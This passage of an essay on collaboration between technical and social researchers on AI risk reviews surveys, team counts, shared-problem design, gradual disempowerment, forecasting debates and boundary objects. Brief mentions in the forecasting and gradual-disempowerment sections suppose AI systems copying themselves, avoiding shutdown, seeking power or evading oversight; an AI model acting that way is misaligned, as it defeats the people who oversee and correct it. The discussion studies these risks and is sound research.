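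The gap between 11% and 78% is partly a result of Silva and Oduro's method, which defined ethics research as research on harm to people and groups and allowed each paper only one label. The 94% figure is better evidence about joint work, because a team that judges its results by automated scores has no obvious role for someone trained in interviews, fieldwork or experiments with people. Most of the literature now judges results this way, and it has grown more than thirtyfold in five years.

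### What researchers report about working across disciplines

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating technical from social researchers in *Studying People to Study AI*, because they asked people for their discipline as well as their community. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical, 26 were "sociotechnical" (a category that included psychology and other social science), 25 worked on governance (policy, law and economics) and 10 worked on philosophy and ethical theory.

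Each person rated how often they collaborated with each of the four areas, from "never" to "always". Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. There were too few philosophers to include in the test.

There is some evidence of reluctance on the technical side. Technical researchers had a weaker preference than sociotechnical researchers for studying people over using benchmarks or other technical methods. The difference was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Some interviewees described qualitative evidence as easy to manipulate, or said that work with human subjects had little prestige in their field.

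But unequal group sizes could produce the same result. Suppose a field has 900 technical and 100 social researchers, and they form 100 mixed pairs. Every social researcher then has a technical partner, but eight out of nine technical researchers have no social partner, even if all of them want one. Technical researchers probably outnumber social researchers in AI risk, so some of the difference would appear without any reluctance.

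Survey respondents also rated barriers to research with human subjects, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. This topic is narrower than barriers to collaboration, but a social researcher would often bring this kind of research to a technical team. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8, lack of collaborators 1.7, and worries about careers only 0.9. One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a planned study estimated to cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.

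Technical researchers rated their uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers, but the two groups did not differ significantly on time or money. A social researcher on the team could resolve the uncertainty about methods, but the study would still need funding. If these ratings are right, introducing people at workshops will achieve less than funding the work they would do afterwards.

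Supervisors matter too, especially for students. One doctoral student's supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, so the student planned to include social questions in the thesis while making it look like ordinary AI research. Other interviewees had mentors who opposed work with human subjects altogether.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference meant to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Attendees are probably more open to other disciplines than most, so collaboration may well be rarer in the field as a whole than among the respondents. Only seven respondents worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about AI companies, where much of the technical work takes place.

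### Counting teams with social scientists

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) provides the most direct count of joint teams. The researchers took 101,919 AI papers posted on a public preprint server between 2014 and 2024 and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications. If at least 90% of these were in computer science and engineering, for example, the author counted as a computer scientist. Authors with a more varied record received two labels. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems.

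On average, teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities devoted 20.9% of their sentences to society, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists alone. But between 2014 and 2024, the first group's share of all sentences about society fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, while the share from teams of only computer scientists rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. The share of papers whose main research question concerned society also fell for the first group, from 28.5% to 5.8%.

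The number of joint papers may have risen even as their share fell, because AI research grew enormously over the decade and computer scientists increasingly took up social questions by themselves. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that social scientists left. The 3.8% also somewhat understates all joint work, because Markus and colleagues counted teams separately if they also included a natural scientist or medical researcher. A political scientist who publishes mostly in computing venues would count as a computer scientist. The social problems category is much broader than AI risk, since it includes work on medical images and hate speech.

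None of these problems seems large enough to explain a fall from 25% to 4%. But Markus and colleagues chose the server because it mainly holds work by technical researchers, so it lacks most joint papers from economics and political science journals.

### What the measurements add up to

The 83.1% figure for safety and ethics could hold whether technical and social researchers work together often or almost never. The main evidence that joint work is rare is therefore the survey and the count of preprint teams, with some support from the safety papers' heavy reliance on automated metrics. These sources have different weaknesses, since the survey relies on self-reports and the other two rely on software that classifies authors and abstracts. All three still indicate that technical researchers work mostly with each other, so this conclusion is fairly safe for computer science papers. The decline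 over time is less certain because only one study measured it.

Much less is known about the social side. A paper like the economists' model of automation and public budgets would probably appear in none of these collections if an economics journal published it. Nobody seems to have counted how often economists and political scientists consult machine-learning researchers.

It is also unclear whether AI risk is unusual. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with random ones, but no real pair of disciplines mixes at random. A comparison with climate research or public health, where natural and social scientists have worked on common problems for longer, would be more useful. Thieser and her colleague have considered comparing AI safety with another area of computer science or with blockchain research. That would help answer the question about sectors, but probably not the one about disciplines.

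No one has measured integration between technical and social researchers. The closest measure is the integration score that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used, but it concerns safety and ethics. It was high for 131 of 3,536 papers. A researcher could use Markus and colleagues' method to find mixed teams and then score those teams' papers for integration, ideally with human readers who haven't first seen the model's explanations.

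## Shared problems

A shared problem is a research question that neither of two groups can answer without results from the other. Technical and social researchers have many topics and worries about AI risk in common, but they may seldom work together on it because they have few shared problems.

### What makes a problem shared

Task interdependence is the extent to which people need each other's work to do their own. The sociologist James Thompson explained in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that it can be weak, one-way or mutual. The branches of a bank can mostly run without each other. A car assembly plant needs the factory that makes its parts, but the factory doesn't need anything the plant makes. An airline's pilots and mechanics need each other's work, because planes need repairs after flying and can't fly again until the repairs are done.

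A problem is shared only if each group depends on the other's work. In the case of the Uppsala economists' budget model, the dependence is one-way at best. The economists could use a better estimate of how fast automation will spread, but an engineer doesn't need a deficit forecast to measure what AI agents can do.

Researchers can have a lot in common without depending on each other. A machine-learning researcher may study AI and employment by testing agents, and a sociologist by interviewing call-centre staff. Both may worry that workers will lose bargaining power and want a law that makes companies report layoffs caused by AI. But if either retired, the other's research would continue unchanged. A funder could check whether the two sides of a grant proposal depend on each other by asking what each could not finish if the other left.

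### From need to integration

The argument for starting with a shared problem is that neither technical nor social researchers can solve it alone, so they keep working together through the tedious parts, such as learning each other's vocabulary. Over time, the argument goes, each field's concepts and results change what the other field does.

The claim about need is almost true by definition, but researchers can avoid working together. They can guess the missing result, as the Uppsala economists did with the pace of automation, read the other field's literature and do that part themselves, or switch to an easier question. The need is real only if a guess isn't good enough for the people who will use the answer.

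It is less clear that needing each other's work keeps people putting in effort. Ruth Wageman tested a similar idea in *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness* (1995), a study of 150 teams of technicians at a large American company. Some teams worked as a group, some individually and some in a mixture of both, and she varied whether the company rewarded the group, the individual or both. Task design mainly affected how well people cooperated, while rewards mainly affected how hard they worked. If this holds for scientists, a political scientist who needs an engineer's data will cooperate willingly but may still put little time into the project if the department counts only papers in political science journals.

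Hall and colleagues describe a study in which scientists were most likely to collaborate when their interests overlapped moderately or strongly, and less likely when the overlap was low or very high. This fits the idea of a shared problem, where partners want the same answer but have different knowledge. The study did not measure whether they kept collaborating when the work became difficult.

For the last step, the closest evidence concerns shared mental models, meaning team members' common understanding of what the task is, how its parts fit together and who knows what. Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010) and found that teams with more of this understanding cooperated and performed better. Most of these teams worked outside science. A team can also perform well without integration, since two authors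 can agree on who writes which chapter and still learn nothing from each other.

### Turning a worry into a question

Many people worry that citizens will lose influence over government as AI takes over work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Different fields could measure these separately, but they would need to combine their measurements to learn whether a public agency that hands more of its decisions to AI agents responds less to the people those decisions affect.

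The technical part is to find out how much the agency has really delegated. A technical researcher could give officials test cases in which the agent's recommendation contains a planted error. If officials catch one error in ten, the agency has in effect delegated about 90% of such decisions, whatever its rules require. Counting signatures wouldn't show this, because an official may sign every decision without changing any.

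The social part is to find out which decisions matter. Citizens can influence an agency much more through some decisions than others, and a political scientist or legal scholar who studies appeals, complaints and lobbying could estimate how much. Let $d_k$ be the share of decisions of type $k$ that the agency has delegated, and $w_k$ the weight of that type in citizens' influence, with the weights adding up to 1. The agency's overall delegation is then

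$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

The following figures are invented, for an agency that pays benefits:

| Type of decision | Cases a year | Weight | Delegated in year 1 | Delegated in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating records | 95,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 99% |
| Deciding who qualifies | 4,900 | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Interpreting the rules | 100 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The share of all cases that are delegated barely changes, from 95.0% to 95.1%. But $D$ rises from 0.18 to 0.48 because the agency has started letting AI agents interpret its rules.

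The researchers also need a measure of how the agency responds to the public, such as the share of well-founded complaints after which it changes its practice. Call this $R$. Agencies that already ignored complaints may be the quickest to automate, so it would be better to compare each agency $i$ with its own past:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the agency's usual responsiveness, $\lambda_t$ captures changes that affect all agencies in year $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. A negative $\beta$ would support the worry, while a positive one would suggest that AI frees staff to deal with complaints. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question, and this study would address a small part of it.

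Each side would need the other's work. Without the planted errors, the political scientist would count rubber-stamped decisions as human ones. Random errors in $D$ also pull the estimate of $\beta$ towards zero, so a noisy measure could hide a loss of influence. Without the weights, the engineer might spend a year testing record updates because there are so many of them.

The study would still leave much of the original worry unaddressed. A few years of data from benefit offices can't test the comparison with states that depend on oil revenue, which concerns whole national budgets over decades. Political scientists would also probably disagree about the weights, so the team would have to report results for several sets of them.

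### Gradual disempowerment as a test case

*Gradual Disempowerment* shows why several fields might need each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures all serve people partly because they can't run without human work and thought.

They also argue that one system can't be relied on to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. The policy solves an economic problem, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. An economist who looked only at incomes would count it as a success.

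None of the authors listed a department in any of the social sciences they call for. Affiliations are an imperfect guide to training, but the authors seem to have drawn much of the paper's social science from reading. The paper cites work by economists on technology that replaces workers and by political scientists on rentier states. A version appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), so specialists in those fields probably had little part in reviewing it.

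Reading another field's work is an easy way to use it, but nobody from that field is there to object to how it is used. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Whether voters, unions or governments would interrupt that progress is a question for political science. Kulveit and colleagues' answer is that companies would use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion. This is plausible, but they support it mainly with examples such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture.

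Later projects mostly addressed one side of the problem. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, helped with the study of Claude conversations, in which Sharma and colleagues defined a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

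This definition covers only single conversations, but the researchers suggest how it might connect to the wider economy. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, and if the assistants distort the values these teams express, more and more of the economy's output will reflect the distortion. Testing this would require tracing work from the chat into a company or a ministry.

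Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments' habit of dealing with visible crises before slow structural risks is itself a cause of disempowerment. Sahoo, the sole author, made this claim about politics while on a fellowship for alignment researchers and presented it at a machine-learning conference workshop.

The concept of gradual disempowerment also needs work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. The MATS fellowship's page *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* describes a research stream that might help. The stream concerns the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and companies will invest less in people once their income comes from AI. One possible project would turn this idea into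 an economic or political science model that researchers can track over time. Such a model would need data on both AI systems and institutions, so it could become a shared problem for technical and social researchers.

### What the workshops achieved

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues have also organised workshops on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists 13 talks at the July 2025 meeting. Only two speakers are listed under a university department in social science or law, and most of the others came from AI research, policy institutes and non-profits.

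One pair of talks came close to a shared problem. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, used historical cases to argue that technological competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states compete. The two approaches depend on each other, because the model indicates which historical rivalries to examine, and history can show whether the model's conditions ever hold. But neither argument seems to require measuring an AI system, so the exchange connected two ways of studying states without involving technical research.

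In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He also thought nobody had proposed a plausible path on which human interests survive, and that the best plan was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The request for hypotheses is probably the more useful lesson for anyone planning such a meeting, because a precise prediction usually makes it obvious whose data could prove it wrong. If the topic is just the future of society, thirteen people can discuss it without needing anything from each other.

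The later meetings invited more social researchers. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed the economist Anton Korinek alongside AI researchers for the San Diego meeting in December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* said the third meeting, in Berkeley in May 2026, would bring together machine learning, economics, political science and sociology. The meeting's questions were still very broad, such as how political systems can adapt to a world that no longer needs people.

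### Where safety and ethics papers meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reached a similar view of shared problems from their study of AI safety and AI ethics papers. "Bridging" the two communities can mean connecting the researchers, reconciling their worldviews or finding problems for them to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied only the problems, and expect joint work on them to bring the communities closer later.

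The two literatures overlap most directly on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Of the 59 bridging papers, 18 dealt with moral reasoning and 15 with reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict what people prefer and use it to train another. Only about a tenth of disengaged papers dealt with each topic. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow.

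But the same topics were just as common in hostile papers. Of the 32 papers classed as radical confrontation, 10 dealt with moral reasoning and 12 with reward modelling. Some questioned whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Whether people cooperate must therefore depend on something other than a shared topic.

Technical robustness, by contrast, was missing from both the hostile papers and the bridging ones. Robustness research may raise fewer ethical questions, or nobody may have stated one in a way that requires both communities to work on it.

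The two fields seem to share a concern about fairness without working on it together. About 47% of bridging papers addressed discrimination or toxic content as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Techniques for measuring and reducing unfairness were less common in papers that engaged with or drew on the other field (18% to 25%, depending on the type of paper) than in disengaged ones (30%). These differences were not statistically significant individually, but there was a similar gap between concern about opaque decisions and work on methods to explain them.

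Of the five areas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest for joint work, conflicts between safeguards may be the best fit for technical and social researchers. Methods that stop a language model from producing toxic text can also make it work worse for marginalised groups. To decide whether a filter does more good than harm, a team has to know how it works, how those groups write, and how the model's failures harm them. Another of their examples is a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than doing either alone. That result matters to both communities, but mathematicians can work on it without a social researcher.

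Only six papers were found that connected the fields on whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together. This gap seems promising, since economists have long studied how sensible individual choices can add up to bad collective results.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less demanding basis for cooperation in *Bridging the gap: the case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI policy* (2021). The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges can agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory that justifies the decision. Stix and Maas proposed that researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects could similarly support selected policies together, each group for its own reasons.

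Rival forecasters have since done something similar in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. One group expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other expected gradual economic growth like that brought by earlier technologies. Both groups still agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself, that developers should be more transparent, and that independent auditors should check them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also try to turn polarised debates into joint work. They start from the view that any good outcome requires people to keep meaningful agency alongside AI and the world to stay stable enough to arrange this.

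Agreements like these can help pass a law, but they don't require researchers to use each other's results. They may also weaken when the details have to be worked out. A fairness researcher may want auditors to compare error rates between groups, while a safety researcher wants them to test whether a system evades oversight. If the auditors can only do one, the choice depends on which reasons for the policy take priority.

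Working out the details of a policy can also give technical and social researchers a shared problem. An audit law, for example, needs tests that predict harm in real use, and designing those tests requires knowing both how models behave and how hospitals or banks will use them. Agreeing on a policy may therefore be a good way to find joint research questions, though it can't replace the research.

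### Does discussing one question produce agreement?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, tried to resolve a disagreement about AI risk through structured discussion. Its paper *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

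For eight weeks, people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
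| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The views barely converged, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. Some of the drop in the concerned group's estimates might have happened anyway, since the organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, and extreme estimates tend to become less extreme when people give them again. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from an earlier and longer tournament, in which four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially move either side.

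Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

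The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An answer that mattered a lot to one group often wouldn't have persuaded the other. Although the groups were considering the same question, they shared few uncertainties about it, and each participant could write down a forecast without any new result from the other side. This was not a shared problem by the definition used here, so the project is weak evidence about what happens when researchers have one. It is better evidence that a well-run discussion may not be enough.

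Adversarial collaborations can do better when the opponents run studies together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These are self-reports from people who agreed to work with an opponent, so beliefs may change less often than the survey suggests.

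The forecasters agreed more when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. How quickly institutions hand over control depends on both what AI can do and what people allow it to do, so a team of technical and social researchers could at least begin to measure it.

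## Boundary objects

Technical and social researchers who share a problem can still disagree about why it matters, what its key terms mean and what would count as an answer. A boundary object lets them work together anyway, because each group can use it in its own way while enough of its structure stays the same for everyone. The idea comes from a study of a zoology museum. Researchers have since used the term so loosely that applying it to AI risk first requires knowing what doesn't count as a boundary object.

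### The museum in Berkeley

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) reconstructs how the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, worked between 1907 and 1939 from letters, field notes and other records. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director.

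The people involved wanted different things from the museum. Alexander wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns replaced them, and had little interest in scientific theory. Grinnell wanted to show that changes in the environment drive natural selection, so he needed detailed records, spanning many decades, of where animals lived. Amateur collectors liked camping and hoped to help conservation, while trappers wanted money. The university's administrators valued the museum for Alexander's funding and the prestige it brought.

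They never settled these differences. Most of them shared the aim of preserving California's nature, and those who didn't could take part for payment. A trapper, for example, could sell the museum a skin without having an opinion on evolution. The arrangement worked imperfectly. Alexander complained in a letter that it was almost impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

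Payment couldn't ensure good information, and a dead bird is of little use to an ecologist who doesn't know where and when it was caught. Grinnell therefore wrote strict rules for preserving and labelling specimens and for taking field notes. He told collectors to write full notes even when the details seemed unimportant, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. Amateurs could follow these rules without studying biology, and the rules didn't interfere with their camping trips.

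Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to these standard methods and to boundary objects such as specimens, field notes and maps. Grinnell designed the methods, but the boundary objects developed as the groups worked together, and no single person or group designed them as such.

This is one case, and the museum succeeded. The surviving records also come mostly from managers, and Star and Griesemer acknowledge that their account has a managerial bias. The trappers and collectors may have had more complaints than the archive contains.

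### What counts as a boundary object

Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as "weakly structured in common use" and strongly structured when one group uses it for its own work. Everyone at the museum could agree that a specimen was a song sparrow from a particular county. That might be enough for an amateur, but Grinnell's staff needed more. They combined specimens and field notes into lists of the species in each area, then into maps that they compared with maps of temperature and other conditions.

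The groups also have to move between the loose version and the precise one. At the museum, the ecologists' exact requirements had to be turned into instructions for the collectors that anyone could follow on a camping trip.

Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, and didn't consider the list complete:

| Type | What it is | Example at the museum | Difference it helps with |
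|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The specimen collection | Groups study different units |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | Groups work at different levels of abstraction |
| Coincident boundaries | One outline that each group fills in differently | Maps of California | Groups have different goals and combine data differently |
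| Standardized form | A fixed set of entries that people in many places fill in | The form for recording a captured animal | Groups work far apart |

The maps are probably the clearest example. Collectors drew campsites and trails on theirs, while biologists shaded in "life zones", areas with similar plants and animals. Both kinds of map had the same state border, so each group could work alone and still refer to the same place.

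The term became very popular, but Star complained in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010) that most people who used it had kept only one of its three components, the idea that different groups can interpret an object differently. They often confused this flexibility with the second component, the movement between loose and precise uses. The third is that the object's structure comes from what the groups need for their work.

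If flexibility were the only criterion, almost anything would count as a boundary object, as the blog Reading Sociology (2011) explains in a summary of Star's paper. A national flag means different things to different people, but they don't use it to do a job together. Star thought the concept was most useful when an organisation or infrastructure connects the groups and they actively work together. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the same paper, suggests that boundary objects may be hard to design because people focus on the objects and neglect the processes that produce them.

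### Packages and negotiating artifacts

Groups can also cooperate by adopting the same theory and methods. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura describes how this happened in American cancer research in the 1970s and 1980s. Molecular biologists offered other scientists a standardized package, made up of a theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes and DNA techniques for testing it. A laboratory that adopted the package got research problems it could realistically solve and the tools to solve them.

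The package spread quickly. The National Institutes of Health funded 54 projects on cancer genes with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983.

Collectors in Berkeley never had to accept Grinnell's theory of evolution, but laboratories that adopted the cancer package also adopted the molecular biologists' view of what cancer is. Fujimura describes this as one group imposing its definition on much of the field. A package can therefore produce more agreement than a boundary object, but it is largely agreement with one group's view. If political scientists began to study AI only by writing automated tests for models, they would be adopting machine learning's package, and the questions they couldn't study with such tests would probably disappear from the joint work.

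New teams have a different problem, because they often have no common standards at all. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, points out that standards are built into much of the original concept, including repositories and standardized forms. She spent over 200 hours with a team of educators, exhibit designers, builders and scientific curators who were planning a travelling exhibition about dogs. They used sketches, tables and drafts to work out what the exhibition should be and who would decide. Lee calls these boundary negotiating artifacts and distinguishes five kinds:

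- *Self-explanation artifacts* are private notes and sketches that help one person or a few close colleagues think.
- *Inclusion artifacts* are proposals that one group makes to the others.
- *Compilation artifacts* bring together information that one group needs from another.
- *Structuring artifacts* are plans that set the order of the work and direct what other people do.
- *Borrowing artifacts* are things that one group takes from another and uses in an unexpected way.

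One designer sketched a small theatre that would show how different cultures have portrayed dogs. The educators, who were already behind schedule, discouraged him from showing the sketch to the curators because they expected the curators to insist on building it. He showed it to the curators at the next meeting, and the theatre went into the exhibition. A sketch like this is a way of winning an argument rather than a way for groups to work in parallel without agreeing.

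In another example, a designer and an educator made a table to show the graphic artists which picture belonged with which label. The table was almost a boundary object, but they had invented the column names as they went along and had to explain it when they handed it over. After a few more exhibitions, it might have become a standard form that needed no explanation.

Teams that build AI products also improvise. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In ordinary software, a designer can specify the interface and leave the rest to engineers. This division works badly for AI, because users' needs also affect the choice of training data and how the model should behave. The practitioners had therefore invented their own documents and prototypes to show each other details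 they would normally hide. They were all building the same product, whereas an economist and an engineer starting a project on AI risk have even fewer common standards, so they will probably need negotiating artifacts before they can have a boundary object.

### When interests conflict

A good shared document can still fail if the groups using it want different outcomes. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between groups, each harder to cross than the one before. Suppose an engineer at an AI company measures how often an AI agent fails at office tasks, and an economist wants to use the result.

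At a syntactic boundary, the engineer and the economist already share a language that covers everything important, so the engineer can send the failure rate and the economist can use it. Carlile calls this transferring knowledge.

A semantic boundary arises when something new makes the common language inadequate. The engineer may count a failure when the agent misses a step in a test, while the economist needs to know when an employer would reject the work. Each has to learn what the other means and translate between the two meanings.

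At a pragmatic boundary, the two sides' interests also conflict. The economist wants to publish the failure rate for each occupation, and the company fears that doing so would lose it customers. Both sides may already understand the rates, so a clearer table won't help. They have to negotiate, and one or both must change how they work. Carlile calls this transforming knowledge.

Groups that need each other's work can still have such conflicts. Carlile developed the framework partly from the fieldwork in *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, on four interdependent product development functions. Each function's knowledge was tied to its own way of working, which caused problems when people had to work across functions.

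In *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, Carlile (2004) applies the framework to jet engines. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost and making its money from servicing them. Its engines had to be easy to service, so the company brought maintenance workers into design. It changed who belonged to the product teams and who had the power to question whom. Its rival Pratt & Whitney bought service companies but made few changes to its engines or organisation, and it usually lost money servicing its own engines.

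Carlile describes a firm's effectiveness at a boundary as a product,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{capacity} \times \text{ability}$$

where capacity is how well the common language, meanings or interests suit the situation, and ability is how well the people involved can use them. Nobody has measured these quantities in the jet engine case, but multiplying them makes a useful point. An excellent form is worth nothing if the people who receive it lack the skill or authority to act on it.

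The story of two companies is only an illustration, since Carlile already knew which one had won, but it suggests what to look for in AI research. If an AI company invites social researchers to comment on its test results but they can't influence what it tests or publishes, it is treating a pragmatic boundary as if it were a syntactic one.

### Which AI risk objects pass the test

Many things circulate among technical and social researchers who study AI risk. A thing is a boundary object in Star's sense only if both groups recognise its structure, each group can make it precise for its own purposes, and the groups use it to work together.

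The word "alignment" doesn't work as a boundary object. An engineer may use it for a model that follows its developer's intentions, and a philosopher for a system that acts on values people could defend. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to a whole society when they propose "ecosystem alignment". Each meaning can be precise, but sharing the word doesn't help the engineer use the philosopher's results. A better candidate would be a collection of chatbot conversations in which people marked the answer they preferred. The engineer could use it to train a model, and a sociologist could check which countries or social groups are missing and ask the engineer to collect more data from them.

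The MIT AI Risk Repository only partly supports joint work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected descriptions of risks from existing frameworks, more than 700 of them in the first version in 2024, and sorted them by cause (for example, whether a human or an AI system was responsible, and whether the harm was intentional) and by subject. It is a repository in Star and Griesemer's sense because a lawyer and an engineer can each take out the part they need, but they can do so without ever working together. The entries also describe possible harms, so a long list under one heading may only mean that many people have written about the same worry.

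The AI Incident Database is the strongest candidate for a boundary object. It is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Editors group reports of the same event under one incident number, and different teams have classified the same incidents for their own purposes. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the kind of harm and who suffered it. Another covers the system's purpose, its AI methods and the technical failure that probably caused the incident. Much like the label on a museum specimen, an incident number lets a social researcher and an engineer each add what they know to the same case.

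Its main weakness is that it relies on journalists, who rarely know why a model failed, so the technical cause is often a guess. More importantly for structural AI risk, some harms don't happen on a particular date. If a government gradually stops listening to people whose work it no longer needs, there may never be an incident to report. A database of yearly observations on institutions would record such harms better.

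Benchmarks mostly fail as boundary objects because scores are comparable only if everyone runs the same test in the same way, which leaves a social researcher little to adapt. For machine-learning researchers, a benchmark is closer to Fujimura's package, since it combines an idea of what counts as progress with the tools to measure it. The benchmarks that Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share would have the same problem unless both communities could change what the tests measure.

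The tasks in a benchmark can be more useful to a mixed team than the score. An engineer could sort the freelance projects behind the Remote Labor Index by the skills the AI agents lacked, and an economist could sort the same projects by occupation. They could then discuss which jobs are harder to automate because the agents lack particular skills.

Safety cases can serve as boundary objects, depending on who writes them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases to justify their designs to regulators.

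Suppose a public agency wants an AI agent to recommend decisions on 5,000 benefit claims a year, and the main claim in its safety case is that fewer than 50 people a year will wrongly lose their benefits for good. If $N$ is the number of claims, $e$ the share the agent wrongly rejects, $c$ the share of these errors that officials catch, and $a$ the share of the remaining victims who appeal successfully, then the number of people harmed is

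$$H = N e (1-c)(1-a)$$

An engineer can estimate $e$ by testing the agent and $c$ by planting errors in the recommendations. A legal scholar can estimate $a$ from appeal records and interviews with claimants. With invented values of 2% for $e$, 10% for $c$ and one third for $a$, the agent makes 100 wrongful rejections, officials miss 90 of them, and 60 people never get their money, so the claim is false. The team can try to fix this by improving the agent, giving officials more time or making appeals easier, and each option changes what someone in the other field has to study next.

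If a company's engineers wrote a safety case alone, they would probably include $e$, and perhaps $c$, but would have to guess $a$. The safety case would be a report for outsiders to read, and nobody from another field would have used it in their work.

### A tool for AI regulatory sandboxes

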